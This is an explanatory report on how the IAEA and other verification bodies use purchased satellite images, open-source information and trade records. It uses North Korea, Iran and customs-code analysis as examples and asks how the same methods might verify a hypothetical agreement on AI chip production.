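# Commercial data in international verification: satellite images, trade records and market research, from nuclear safeguards to AI chips

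## What a verification body is and where its information comes from

A verification body is an international organisation that checks whether states do what an agreement requires of them. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that states do not use civilian nuclear material and facilities to make weapons. It calls this work safeguards. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, does a similar job for chemical weapons. A verification body produces a finding, which is a formal conclusion about whether a state has complied. It cannot force anyone to comply, and governments decide what to do about the finding.

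A state that breaks an agreement is unlikely to say so in its official reports, so a verification body also needs other information, some of which is for sale. The IAEA licenses satellite images from commercial operators. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, judges its members' output by averaging estimates from outside firms and agencies. Companies also sell a good deal of information about AI chip production, and a body checking an agreement on AI might use it in a similar way. Whether that would work depends on how the existing arrangements operate and where they fail.

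Many agreements have no verification body, because the parties inspect each other. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, watching the trucks leave, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyses 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties of 1959 to 2015. The parties did the inspecting 95% of the time in bilateral treaties. In multilateral treaties, an institution supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times as often as in bilateral ones.

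The number of states involved explains much of the difference. The IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025, according to its report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). If each of those states had to inspect every other, there would be 18,145 pairs to arrange. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find a neutral secretariat's findings harder to dismiss as political. That is plausible, but their counts show only who does the inspecting, not whose findings states believe.

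### The IAEA's three streams

According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, the agency sorts what it learns about a country into three categories: information from the state, information from the agency's own safeguards activities, and other relevant information.

The great majority of the information comes from the state's own declarations, which are official reports on its facilities, stocks or output. Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material. Many also have an additional protocol, which requires them to report more and gives inspectors access to more places. A state with both submits accounts of its nuclear material, advance notice of transfers and the designs of its facilities. The accounts include itemised lists of the type, quantity, form and location of the material at each facility (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA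 Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

Inspectors then test the declarations by measuring and sampling material, sealing containers, and leaving cameras running between visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the total at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. Much of this work is accounting. The material a plant held at the start of a period, plus what came in and minus what went out, should equal what inspectors find at the end. A gap too large to be explained by measurement error is a reason to investigate further. Even for this work, the agency relies partly on outside laboratories. Its analytical network includes 26 qualified laboratories in member states and the European Commission, and the IAEA runs regular comparison exercises among them to catch poor results.

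The third stream takes in everything else, from newspaper articles to satellite images and trade records.

For each state, a group of IAEA staff continually compares the three streams, a process the agency calls State evaluation. They check whether the declarations agree with one another, with the inspectors' findings and with the outside information. When something does not fit, the agency first raises it with the state. Krawec argues that the IAEA works because of this cross-checking. A state that falsifies its accounts also has to make the instrument readings, and every satellite image and shipping record, match them.

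Outside information matters most for things a state has not declared, because inspectors cannot count fuel rods in a building they do not know about. To look for undeclared activities, the IAEA relies on complementary access, meaning visits to places beyond the declared nuclear material, and on analysts at headquarters, who collect and validate information from other sources. Inspectors may visit a site because an image shows an unexplained new building there, even if the declarations gave no reason to go.

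The third stream cannot replace the other two. In June 2025, 13 states had an old version of the small quantities protocol, a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The old text suspends both the state's duty to submit an initial report on all its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to verify. The IAEA reports that it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for these states. It can still buy images of their territory and read their newspapers, but it has no declaration to compare this information with and no right to check it on the ground.

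### Who controls outside information, and who can check it

Most of the third stream is open-source information, which anyone may lawfully obtain, free or for a fee. The free part includes government documents, scientific papers, news reports and what plant operators publish about themselves. Its publishers control it and can stop releasing it at any time, and they are often the state under review or one of its companies. But everyone can check it, so an accused state can read the same document as its accuser and dispute what it means.

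Commercial data is the part of open-source information that companies sell under licence, such as satellite images, shipment records and market research. The IAEA therefore classes satellite images as open-source information, even though it pays for them. The seller decides what to collect, what to charge and whom the buyer may show the data to. In principle anyone with the money can buy the same product and check it, but some products are much easier to check than others. A buyer can compare a satellite image with another company's image of the same place on the same day. A market research firm's estimate of chip output is harder to check, because it often rests on interviews and a model that the firm keeps private, even from its customers.

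Third-party information comes from another state, often from its intelligence services. That state decides what to hand over, when, and with how much explanation. The IAEA says that such information is a very small part of what it has, that it is given voluntarily, and that the agency validates it and then corroborates it against its other information. The accused state is less able to check it, because a government protecting a spy or an intercepted phone call will rarely let the accused examine the evidence. The accused can therefore always call it a forgery, and outsiders have no good way to settle the matter.

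### National technical means

Much third-party information comes from what arms control treaties call national technical means, a state's own satellites and other sensors, which it uses to monitor whether other states comply. In their Cold War agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors, and in some cases not to conceal things from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten non-interference clauses and seven bans on concealment in their dataset, all in bilateral treaties.

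A multilateral body usually has no such means of its own. Spy satellites are expensive, and the few states that have them also use them for military purposes, which they would not want to reveal to a secretariat with staff from all over the world. The body's members would also have to agree on where to point the cameras. The best-known exception is the International Monitoring System, a network of 337 facilities built for the treaty banning nuclear tests. It belongs to the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for that treaty. But its stations are meant to detect only explosions, and the treaty fixed that purpose in advance.

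A verification body that wants to see inside a country without being there can persuade its members to build a shared network, accept what individual states choose to give it, or buy data. For the IAEA, bought images are the nearest thing to having its own satellite. A body that buys data doesn't have to wait for a friendly government's tip, but it depends on a company, and every company is subject to some government's laws.

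### A hypothetical agreement on AI chips

Suppose a group of states agreed to declare each year how many advanced AI chips they make. Data centres use these chips to train and run large AI models, and the number a country holds limits how much computation it can devote to AI. A verification body would have to decide whether to believe the declared totals.

Making such a chip takes three main steps. In wafer fabrication, a plant called a fab prints the processor's circuits onto a silicon disc, or wafer, and the manufacturer then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Other plants make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory dies that feed data to the processor quickly. Advanced packaging joins processor dies and memory into a finished chip. Manufacturers then test the chips and assemble them into servers. One published draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation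 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would monitor all of these stages.

Very few companies do this work. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates their packaging, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The paper argues that this concentration makes monitoring production feasible. It probably does for chips from today's supply chain, but monitoring would be harder if a state built a separate one. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips available to it while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should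 involve humans, Bessent says*). He has an interest in saying so. But even a lagging industry would produce chips that somebody has to count, and neither TSMC's order book nor estimates of it would include them.

(Taiwan is an awkward case for any agreement among states, since most governments do not recognise it as one. The IAEA has met the problem before, and adds Taiwan in a footnote to its count of states with safeguards agreements.)

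An outside check would matter because a state's declared total can be false in ways that a visit to a declared plant does not reveal. The state might leave out a fab, or describe some of its chips as falling just below the agreed threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors confirm that a fab has the capacity its owner claims and makes nothing unauthorised, but they would mostly visit fabs the state had declared.

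The production steps offer a way round this, because each finished chip uses a known quantity of parts. In an invented example, a state declares one million chips of a design that needs eight memory stacks each, so it should have used about eight million stacks. Trade records and market research suggest that ten million went to its packaging plants. The extra two million would be enough for 250,000 more chips, but they might instead be in a warehouse, scrapped or used in another product. The discrepancy is therefore a lead, which justifies a question or an inspection but does not prove a breach. Even a perfect count would not show what the chips are for, since, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, the same cluster of processors can train medical models and cyberweapons.

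As of early December 2026, no international body verifies any agreement on AI, and no negotiations to create one are publicly known. In July, 29 countries agreed to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. It aims to promote cooperation and governance, and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions no inspection role. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework with "independent and credible oversight" within a year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The US–China talks described in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) concern incident warnings, testing methods and misuse.

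### Four tests for purchased data

If such a body did exist, it would need to ask four things about any data it thought of buying.

The first is accuracy, and the accuracy needed depends on the size of the cheating the body hopes to catch. If a firm's estimate of chip output can be 20% off in either direction, the body cannot use it to catch a state that makes 1.15 million chips and declares one million, because the difference is within the margin of error. A satellite image may be good enough to show whether a building exists, while an estimate of what goes on inside is useless.

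Data is independent if it does not come, even indirectly, from a party with a stake in the answer. A market research firm that gets its figures from the same manufacturers that supply the state's declaration adds nothing to that declaration. Similarly, when several estimates rest on one source or assumption, their errors are correlated, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks.

Admissibility is whether the body may use the data in a finding. Both the agreement and the seller's licence have to permit it. If the body may read a report but may not show it to the accused state, or to the members who must vote, it can probably use the report only as a lead.

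Acceptance by states is the test a verification body can do least to meet. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reported that in November 2026 President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Days earlier, the United States, South Korea and eight other countries had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. According to VOA, China's foreign ministry responded by objecting to closed and exclusive groupings. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory are based in the United States or South Korea. If a verification body used those companies' shipment figures to question China's declared total, Beijing could reject the figures because of where they came from, even if they were accurate.

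## How the IAEA came to buy satellite images, and what they show

### The North Korean images of 1993

In February 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, met in private to look at satellite images of North Korea. The images came from American intelligence.

The dispute had begun when inspectors took samples at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear centre. North Korea had declared that it separated a small amount of plutonium, a material for nuclear weapons, once, in 1990, but the results suggested that it had done so several times. Extra plutonium would have left extra waste, so the agency asked to visit two nearby sites where it thought the waste might be. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military. The American images appeared to show that it had also tried to disguise the sites, partly by covering them with earth. On 25 February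 the Board called on North Korea to let inspectors in. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states accept safeguards.

The samples gave the agency a reason to ask for access that did not depend on American intelligence. Its position was weaker with the images, because it could not choose when they were taken, order another or go to a second supplier, and they came from the United States, North Korea's chief adversary.

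Buying images would not have helped much at the time, because the ones on sale were too coarse. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015) traces how slowly they improved. Landsat, the American government's civilian satellite programme, began in 1972 with images that could not distinguish objects less than about 80 metres across. The French satellite SPOT-1, launched in 1986, resolved 10 metres. Pabian considers it the first commercial satellite with even limited potential for verification. American spy satellites that operated into the 1980s resolved details smaller than 61 centimetres.

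A building 50 metres long and 20 metres wide fills ten pixels in an image with 10-metre pixels, enough to show that something is there. With half-metre pixels, it fills 4,000 pixels, and an analyst can look for vents, loading doors and parked lorries. Commercial images came close to that resolution only after September 1999, when an American company launched IKONOS, a satellite with a resolution of about one metre.

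### The Swedish blueprint

By then the IAEA had firmer legal ground for using such images. In May 1997 its Board had approved the model text of the additional protocol. In *IAEA Safeguards*, Andersson (2000) took the view that this gave the agency a legal basis for comparing open-source information with states' declarations. Andersson worked for SSC Satellitbild, a Swedish satellite-imagery company that the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate had commissioned to study how the IAEA might use commercial images. A first study proposed a small imagery unit inside the agency, and a second, in January 2000, set out how to build it.

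The main version had four experts with an advanced PC system that could handle several hundred images a year. They would produce three dossiers a week, each on one site or question, for about $1.5 million a year, or roughly $10,000 a dossier. A unit of three would have cost about $0.9 million, and a unit of five, with considerably more capacity, about $1.7 million. Salaries alone would not produce such uneven steps, so images and equipment probably explain much of the difference. Andersson also expected the total to depend heavily on how the agency negotiated price and service with suppliers.

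Each of the four experts could take charge of one job: producing dossiers, preparing reference material, monitoring known sites, or running the image database. The agency was to run pilot studies for six to twelve months, then a trial phase of one or two years, and reach normal operation after three years.

Andersson recommended that suppliers be responsible for finding and delivering the best set of images of each facility. This would have saved the agency work but let the seller choose what the analysts saw. An imagery company had some interest in recommending that the IAEA buy images and that suppliers do more of the work. Still, the proposed $1.5 million was not extravagant, and the agency soon adopted the basic idea.

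In 2001 the IAEA set up its own Satellite Imagery Analysis Unit. According to Pabian, the unit was meant to let the agency analyse images independently and combine them with other information, including what states handed over. The agency's own staff now decided what an image showed. The unit also gave the agency some choice of dates and suppliers, which the Board had lacked in 1993, though the agency still had to buy the images.

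### From an order to a site plan

Andersson listed five uses for satellite images: providing reference material on a site, confirming information the agency already had, watching for changes, testing claims from other open sources, and detecting undeclared activities. The last is the hardest because analysts may not know where to look.

The agency narrows the search by working out how a state could obtain material for a weapon. The IAEA explained in its 2025 safeguards report that, for a growing number of states, staff map the possible routes and estimate how long each would take. A "near term" route takes two years or less. The agency checks short routes, and those that use the most sensitive material, most often and most intensively. Experts from member states helped the agency define a model undeclared facility, including the equipment and surrounding industry the facility would need.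 The agency uses the model to estimate times, but these requirements are also a reasonable guide to what might be visible from above.

Once analysts have a place in mind, they can search a provider's catalogue of existing images or order a new one. An archived image can show a site before anybody suspected it, and the owner can no longer change what it shows. Ordering a new image gives the agency more control over the date and the type of sensor, but the weather may spoil the picture, and the site's owner may be able to predict when the satellite will pass.

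Ordering images also reveals which places interest the agency. If it suddenly asks for ten pictures of an unremarkable valley, the supplier will notice, and the supplier's government may find out too. Andersson's blueprint includes a section on keeping coverage confidential and another on preventing anyone from manipulating the images. A body that checked AI agreements would have the same confidentiality problem when it bought market research. If it commissioned a study of one packaging plant, the research firm, and perhaps the plant's owner, would learn what it suspected.

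After the purchase, analysts first tie the image to map coordinates so that they can overlay pictures from different dates. Otherwise a building may seem to have moved because the satellite photographed it from another angle. They then enhance the image, commonly by using a sharp black-and-white picture to add detail to a coarser colour one. Both the original and the corrected version go into a database for later comparison.

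An analyst then has to interpret the image, and serious mistakes happen at this step. Pabian lists three. A "mystery complex" in China was a group of commercial factories. A suspected centrifuge plant in Syria was a cotton mill (a different place from the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007). In Iran, a round concrete foundation that suggested a reactor turned out to belong to a hotel. In each case, the image showed a real structure of roughly the right shape, but its purpose was misjudged. A sharper image might have helped with the hotel, but even a very good image of a textile factory's roof may not show what machines are underneath.

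A chip factory, or fab, would pose the same difficulty. It is a large building that needs a lot of electricity and very pure water, so a state would struggle to hide its construction from regular imaging. But a fab that makes AI processors can look much like one that makes phone chips, and satellite images cannot show how many chips a fab has finished.

To reduce such errors, analysts compare the image with what the state has reported. Under the additional protocol, a state describes every building on a nuclear site and supplies a map. Analysts can match the map against the image and mark any building that is missing from the declaration or whose size does not fit its stated use. Inspectors can take the resulting labelled site plan with them. In Andersson's scheme, the inspectors' findings on the ground then went into a reference database, so that later analysts would know what each type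 of building looked like from above.

The site plan and the analysis then go to the group that carries out the State evaluation for that country.

### How many images, and who pays

In 2019 the IAEA acquired 1,951 satellite images. Andersson had originally proposed several hundred a year.

The agency also uses images outside safeguards. After the earthquake and tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant, it obtained 157 images of Japan between 11 March and the end of May 2011, 130 of them donated. Suppliers have good reasons to donate images after a disaster, because they help with the emergency and bring good publicity. A verification body could not expect donations for an investigation that might embarrass the supplier's own government or a large customer, and would have to budget for the full price.

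The number of images bought is a poor guide to cost, because the price depends on resolution, urgency, whether the picture already exists, and how many people the licence allows to see it. In its 2025 account of the satellite services it uses, the IAEA gave neither a price nor a number of images. According to the IAEA's *Enhancing capabilities for nuclear verification*, the regular budget covers core work such as inspections, but developing new capabilities depends heavily on extra contributions from member states and other partners, in money or in kind. A few governments that choose to contribute can therefore have a good deal of influence over which tools the agency acquires, and a new body with a smaller budget would be more exposed to that influence.

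### Streaming, radar and frequent passes

The IAEA reported that by 2025 it was using online streaming of satellite images, as well as radar sensors and satellites that often return to the same place. Its staff could also select images directly from a provider's online catalogue. This differs from the arrangement Andersson recommended, because staff who know what they are looking for can now choose images themselves, without explaining their needs to a seller.

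With streaming, an analyst can open images through the provider's system instead of waiting for the company to deliver files. This makes it easier to check places where nothing is likely to be happening, which is useful when the agency has many sites to watch. The number of images acquired, such as the 1,951 in 2019, will also become a less reliable measure of how much the agency looks at. But the provider may be able to see which places the agency views, and it could end the service more easily than it could take back a file.

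Radar images come from synthetic aperture radar, which sends out microwave pulses and builds a picture from the echoes as the satellite moves. Unlike an ordinary camera, it works at night and through cloud. The pictures are harder to read, because metal objects glare and tall buildings seem to lean towards the sensor. Diplomats on the Board cannot easily judge them without help. Radar is most useful for showing that something has changed, and an analyst can then look for an ordinary photograph to find out what.

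One picture of a lorry at a gate shows only that a lorry was there at one moment. With daily images, analysts can tell whether lorries come regularly, when the traffic began and whether it stopped after the agency asked about it. But the more analysts rely on frequent images, the more a gap in supply hurts their work, and the 2026 restrictions on images of the Middle East threatened to create such a gap.

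### Iran after June 2025

Since June 2025 the IAEA has depended on commercial images for much of what it knows about Iran's damaged nuclear sites. Israel attacked several of Iran's nuclear facilities from 13 June, and the United States attacked three on 22 June. The agency stopped verification when the attacks began and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the IAEA (2025) told its Board that it was still monitoring the sites through commercial images and open sources.

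By late February 2026, inspectors had returned to every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material. But Iran gave them no access to the damaged facilities, which included its known enrichment plants. Enrichment raises uranium's share of the isotope U-235, which can sustain a chain reaction.

The most worrying material was uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it when the attacks began. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Associated Press that the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The agency's guidelines call for inspectors to verify such material every month.

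According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (27 February 2026), satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. On 6 February the agency wrote to Iran, asking to inspect the tunnels and verify the material as soon as possible. Iran replied the same day that normal safeguards were untenable in the circumstances and that the tunnels had been the target of illegal attacks, and it did not let the inspectors in.

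The images gave the agency a good lead, but they could not show what the vehicles were for. Iran might have been moving uranium out, bringing equipment in, clearing rubble or protecting the entrance against another attack. *Satellite Images Show Iran Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions*, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, offers some evidence for the last explanation. It includes an image from the company Vantor, dated 10 February, in which soil covers tunnel entrances at Isfahan. But lorries that brought soil could also have taken something away, and the soil blocks the view of the entrances.

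The small volume of the uranium makes this worse. It was in a compound called uranium hexafluoride, and as a solid, the amount containing 440.9 kilograms of uranium would fill about 130 litres, less than a bathtub. Containers take up considerably more room, but a few ordinary lorries could probably carry all of it. An analyst who watched every vehicle leave would still not know which ones carried the uranium. AI chips pose much the same problem, because they are small and valuable enough to travel in any lorry.

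In the same report, the IAEA wrote that it had also seen activity at other damaged facilities, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, but without access it could not confirm the activity's "nature and purpose". This caution was justified because both plants had been attacked, and one would expect to see people and machinery there whether Iran was clearing up or rebuilding.

The report doesn't identify the company that took the images or give the dates on which the vehicles appeared. The agency's interpretation is therefore hard to check, even though the images are on sale. An outsider could only buy images of Isfahan from about the right period and hope to see the same traffic. The agency may have had good reasons to leave these details out, such as licence terms or not wanting to reveal how often it looks. But a state under suspicion can fairly ask for an image's date and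 source.

### What the images established in 2026

Images were more useful for checking whether buildings had been damaged. On 28 February 2026, the day after the agency issued its report, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA once more stopped its inspections. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) records what the agency saw in satellite images over the following weeks. On 3 March the agency observed damage to the entrance buildings of the fuel enrichment plant at Natanz. At the Bushehr nuclear power plant, it saw a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

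Iran reported an attack on the heavy water plant at Khondab on 27 March, and two days later the agency observed severe damage there in an image. Iran's report supplied the date and cause, and the image confirmed the damage. The agency did not need to send an inspector into a country at war to learn this.

A satellite image shows that something happened before the satellite passed, but only an earlier image of the same place can show how long before. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, published a Persian version of the agency's November 2026 report under the title *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). It gives 29 March as the date of the attack on Khondab, but that was the date the agency observed the damage. The mistake is harmless here, but a similar one could matter in a dispute over whether a state had built something before or after an agreement came into force.

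The satellite images added nothing to the agency's accounting of Iran's uranium. The agency based its figure of 440.9 kilograms on information from Iran, earlier inspections and the operating records of Iran's plants, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it before the first attacks. In June 2026, after a year of satellite monitoring, the agency was still giving the same estimate for the same date. It could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had by then, what form it was in or where it was.

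The agency also could not conclude that Iran had diverted the material. The Iranian outlet Tabnak points out that the November report emphasizes the agency's inability to verify and does not in itself prove diversion. Tabnak has reason to stress this, but it is correct. A verification body would be claiming knowledge it did not have if it treated a lack of access as proof of cheating, or a lack of suspicious images as proof of compliance. A state could benefit from the second error by hiding its activity in deep tunnels.

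One of Iran's deep tunnel complexes, known as Pickaxe Mountain, lies two kilometres south of the Natanz enrichment site. In 2020 the head of Iran's nuclear programme announced work on an underground hall near Natanz for assembling centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* uses commercial images to follow construction at Pickaxe Mountain. The IAEA has asked for information about the site and access to it, but Iran has reportedly never answered. Outsiders can therefore see construction on the surface but can't tell from it what Iran intends to put inside.

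On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about another plant, a new enrichment facility at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled when the bombing began. On 13 November 2026 the agency told its members in a confidential report that it still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), which carries a Reuters account of the report. The agency has been studying images of the entrance to those tunnels but still cannot tell whether the plant is inside.

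Under a provision known as modified Code 3.1, a state must send the IAEA design information for a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Iran stopped applying the provision in February 2021, although the IAEA maintains that no state may suspend it unilaterally. If Iran had followed the rule, the agency would probably have known where the plant was before the bombing began, and its analysts could have monitored the site.

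## How the IAEA uses open sources and trade records

### The Open Source Information System

Analysts need some idea where an undeclared plant might be before they can search satellite images for it. Published material can provide clues, such as a company's announcement of a contract for unusual equipment or a university paper on separating isotopes with lasers. Since the mid-1990s the IAEA has kept such material in an internal database, the Open Source Information System (OSIS).

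At first staff did most of the work by hand. They searched the web, printed pages as PDFs and ran scripts to load the files (Skoeld, Courbon and Spence, *OSIS 2.0*, 2018). The agency began to automate more of this in 2016 and launched a new version of the system in early 2018.

Krawec describes the current process, which starts with the agency's list of keywords on nuclear materials, technologies and the fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel). Twice a day, software uses these keywords to collect new items from the web, including news reports, government publications, company announcements, scientific papers, social media posts, photos, video and audio. It tags each item with the country, the facility, the author or publisher, and the stage of the fuel cycle, and ranks it by its likely relevance to safeguards. An analyst then accepts or discards the item and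 corrects any wrong tags. Each analyst covers a set of countries, and the accepted items go into the State evaluations for those countries.

Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day reviewing open-source items. In 2009, search procedures already cut thousands of items down to hundreds, which analysts reviewed every day, according to *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA* (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2009). Skoeld and colleagues consider it essential that a person judges relevance. But an analyst with five minutes will look mostly at the top of the list, so the ranking probably matters more than the formal division of labour between software and analysts suggests.

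Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, point out that a keyword search finds only documents that contain the chosen terms. It might miss a paper that called a centrifuge rotor a "thin-walled rotating cylinder". The IAEA has shown interest in software that measures how similar documents are, which could help. Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude (2024), in *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges*, report that machine learning has already improved the collection and review of information, though they work for the agency that is developing the tools.

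Some of what the system collects will also be false. Parada and colleagues warn that generative AI makes it easier to plant fake information in open sources, and a state could do so to incriminate a rival or bury real news about itself. Language is another obstacle. Barletta and colleagues mention regional collection centres, set up with member states' help, that gave the agency material it would otherwise have missed.

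Krawec proposes a similar database for AI, with company disclosures, patents, research papers and shipping information on computing hardware. Independent researchers could build it without any government's consent, and Krawec rates the idea as highly feasible, which seems right. But unlike OSIS, which is internal, Krawec's database would be public, so it would also show a state which of its activities outsiders had noticed.

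### Why the agency studies trade

A state that builds a secret enrichment plant usually has to buy some of the equipment abroad. The IAEA learned how much this matters in December 2003, when Libya's covert weapons programme came to light and exposed an international network of suppliers. *Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen, 2009) reports that the agency had picked up weak indications in Libya beforehand but had not known whether they were important. In November 2004 the agency set up a Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit, which Tarvainen later headed.

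States' own declarations leave out much of this trade. The additional protocol requires a state to report its exports of listed nuclear equipment, but to confirm its imports only if the agency asks. Janssens, Cojazzi and colleagues, in *Innovation in Safeguards R&D and EU Contributions to Strengthening the Global Safeguards*, find this surprising, because a State evaluation concerns one country, and that country's imports would seem to be the most relevant information. The list also omits dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses.

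Trade records can fill part of the gap, and they matter most for states that have not accepted the additional protocol. Open sources are the main source of information on those states' trade in nuclear equipment, according to Renda, Kim and colleagues in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*. Where a protocol is in force, trade records can corroborate the state's declarations. They are of little use for detecting theft of declared material from a declared plant, which inspectors' measurements can reveal much more directly.

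Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes the work of Malin Ardhammar, a senior analyst at the agency. Analysts monitor some goods regularly, such as uranium and reactor parts, and look into others case by case, including lasers, carbon fibre and mass spectrometers. Ardhammar compares what a state has declared with trade records and other sources, checking quantities, dates, places, and the names and addresses of suppliers and recipients. When she finds an outlier that suggests an undeclared transfer, the agency can ask the state about it or arrange an inspection.

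Trade analysis can affect inspections even if it finds nothing suspicious. Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance*, explain that the IAEA uses it in estimating how long each route to a weapon would take, so a country that has imported machine tools useful for one of those routes may face more frequent checks.

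### Free statistics and paid shipment records

Nearly all trade data comes from forms that importers or exporters submit to customs. How much of a form outsiders can see depends on the government. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, has helped the IAEA find and assess such data since 2007. It catalogued the available services, and *World Trade Data* (2010) reports that they provided two kinds of data: official statistics, which covered the whole world and were often free, and records of individual shipments, which typically came from private companies.

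A statistical record gives the total value and quantity of one category of goods that one country traded with another in a month or a year. *Understanding nuclear trade*, by Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, describes the main collections of these records. Comtrade, the United Nations database, had the widest coverage, with annual figures from 150 reporting countries. The European Union's Comext had monthly figures going back to 1995.

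A shipment record is much closer to the original form. It may include the port, the date, the names of the buyer and seller, and a written description of the goods. The names are usually more useful to an investigator than another decade of totals. But coverage depended on which governments released the forms, and for Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States the survey found only import records. Online services rarely had records from before 2004. *Tracking Proliferation through Trade Data* (2017) notes that trade data had become cheaper and more widely available over the previous decade, though services still differed a good deal in content and price.

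Official statistics may not show trade in sensitive goods. In the EU and several other places, statistical offices treat a figure as confidential if it would identify a single shipment. This is more likely when few companies trade in a product, and few companies make centrifuge parts or high-bandwidth memory.

Trade data bought from a private company still depends on governments. The company may combine several countries' records and make them easier to search, but the records come from customs. If two companies resell the same customs forms, a body that subscribes to both still has only one source.

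There appears to be no public record of which paid trade services, if any, the IAEA has licensed. Barletta and colleagues wrote that the agency had access to subscription databases, "mainly for scientific and technical information", but did not name them. In *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities*, Marinova (2014) writes that the agency's import and export data come from "publicly available statistical trade databases". Mead names Comtrade and national statistics offices as sources.

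These accounts suggest that the IAEA uses official statistics for most of its routine work. They do not rule out that it also pays for shipment records, and it might have good reason not to disclose a subscription, since naming the provider would show states whose records it could see. Either way, there is no published IAEA contract for shipment data that someone drafting a licence for an AI verification body could copy.

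### One code, many goods

To search these databases, an analyst needs an HS code, a number in the Harmonized System, which customs services use to classify traded goods. The system has about 5,000 groups of goods, and its codes get longer as the categories get narrower. For example, Chapter 90 covers many kinds of instruments, from cameras to surgical tools, heading 9026 covers instruments that measure liquids and gases, and subheading 9026.20 covers those that measure pressure. Countries can add more digits to the six-digit codes, but international comparisons generally can't use them.

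The six-digit customs codes in trade records are rarely specific enough to identify nuclear-related goods. For example, export-control lists include a type of pressure transducer, a sensor that can measure the pressure of uranium gas in a centrifuge plant. Chemical plants and semiconductor factories use the same device. An exporter would most likely declare it under code 9026.20, which also covers ordinary pressure gauges. An analyst will therefore find a large volume of imports under that code, most of them unrelated to uranium.

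Price can help to separate controlled transducers from other instruments. Versino and colleagues put the controlled transducers at around $1,000 each, well above ordinary gauges and well below the most sophisticated instruments. They took two years of monthly exports to one unnamed country under customs code 9026.20 and kept only those with an average price between $800 and $1,200. This left a much shorter list of transactions that might justify a question.

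The filter works best on individual shipments. Monthly statistics give only an average price, which can hide a controlled item or falsely suggest one. Suppose, with invented prices, that a country imports one controlled transducer for $1,000 and 99 gauges for $50 each in the same month from the same supplier country. The average is $59.50, so the filter misses the transducer. If the country instead imports nine gauges at $100 each and one laboratory instrument at $9,100, the average is $1,000, so the filter flags the imports even though they include no controlled transducers.

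Some codes are much more informative than others. Versino, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016–2020*, ranked them by the chance that trade under a code is for nuclear use:

P(nuclear | HS) = P(nuclear | NSG) × P(NSG | HS)

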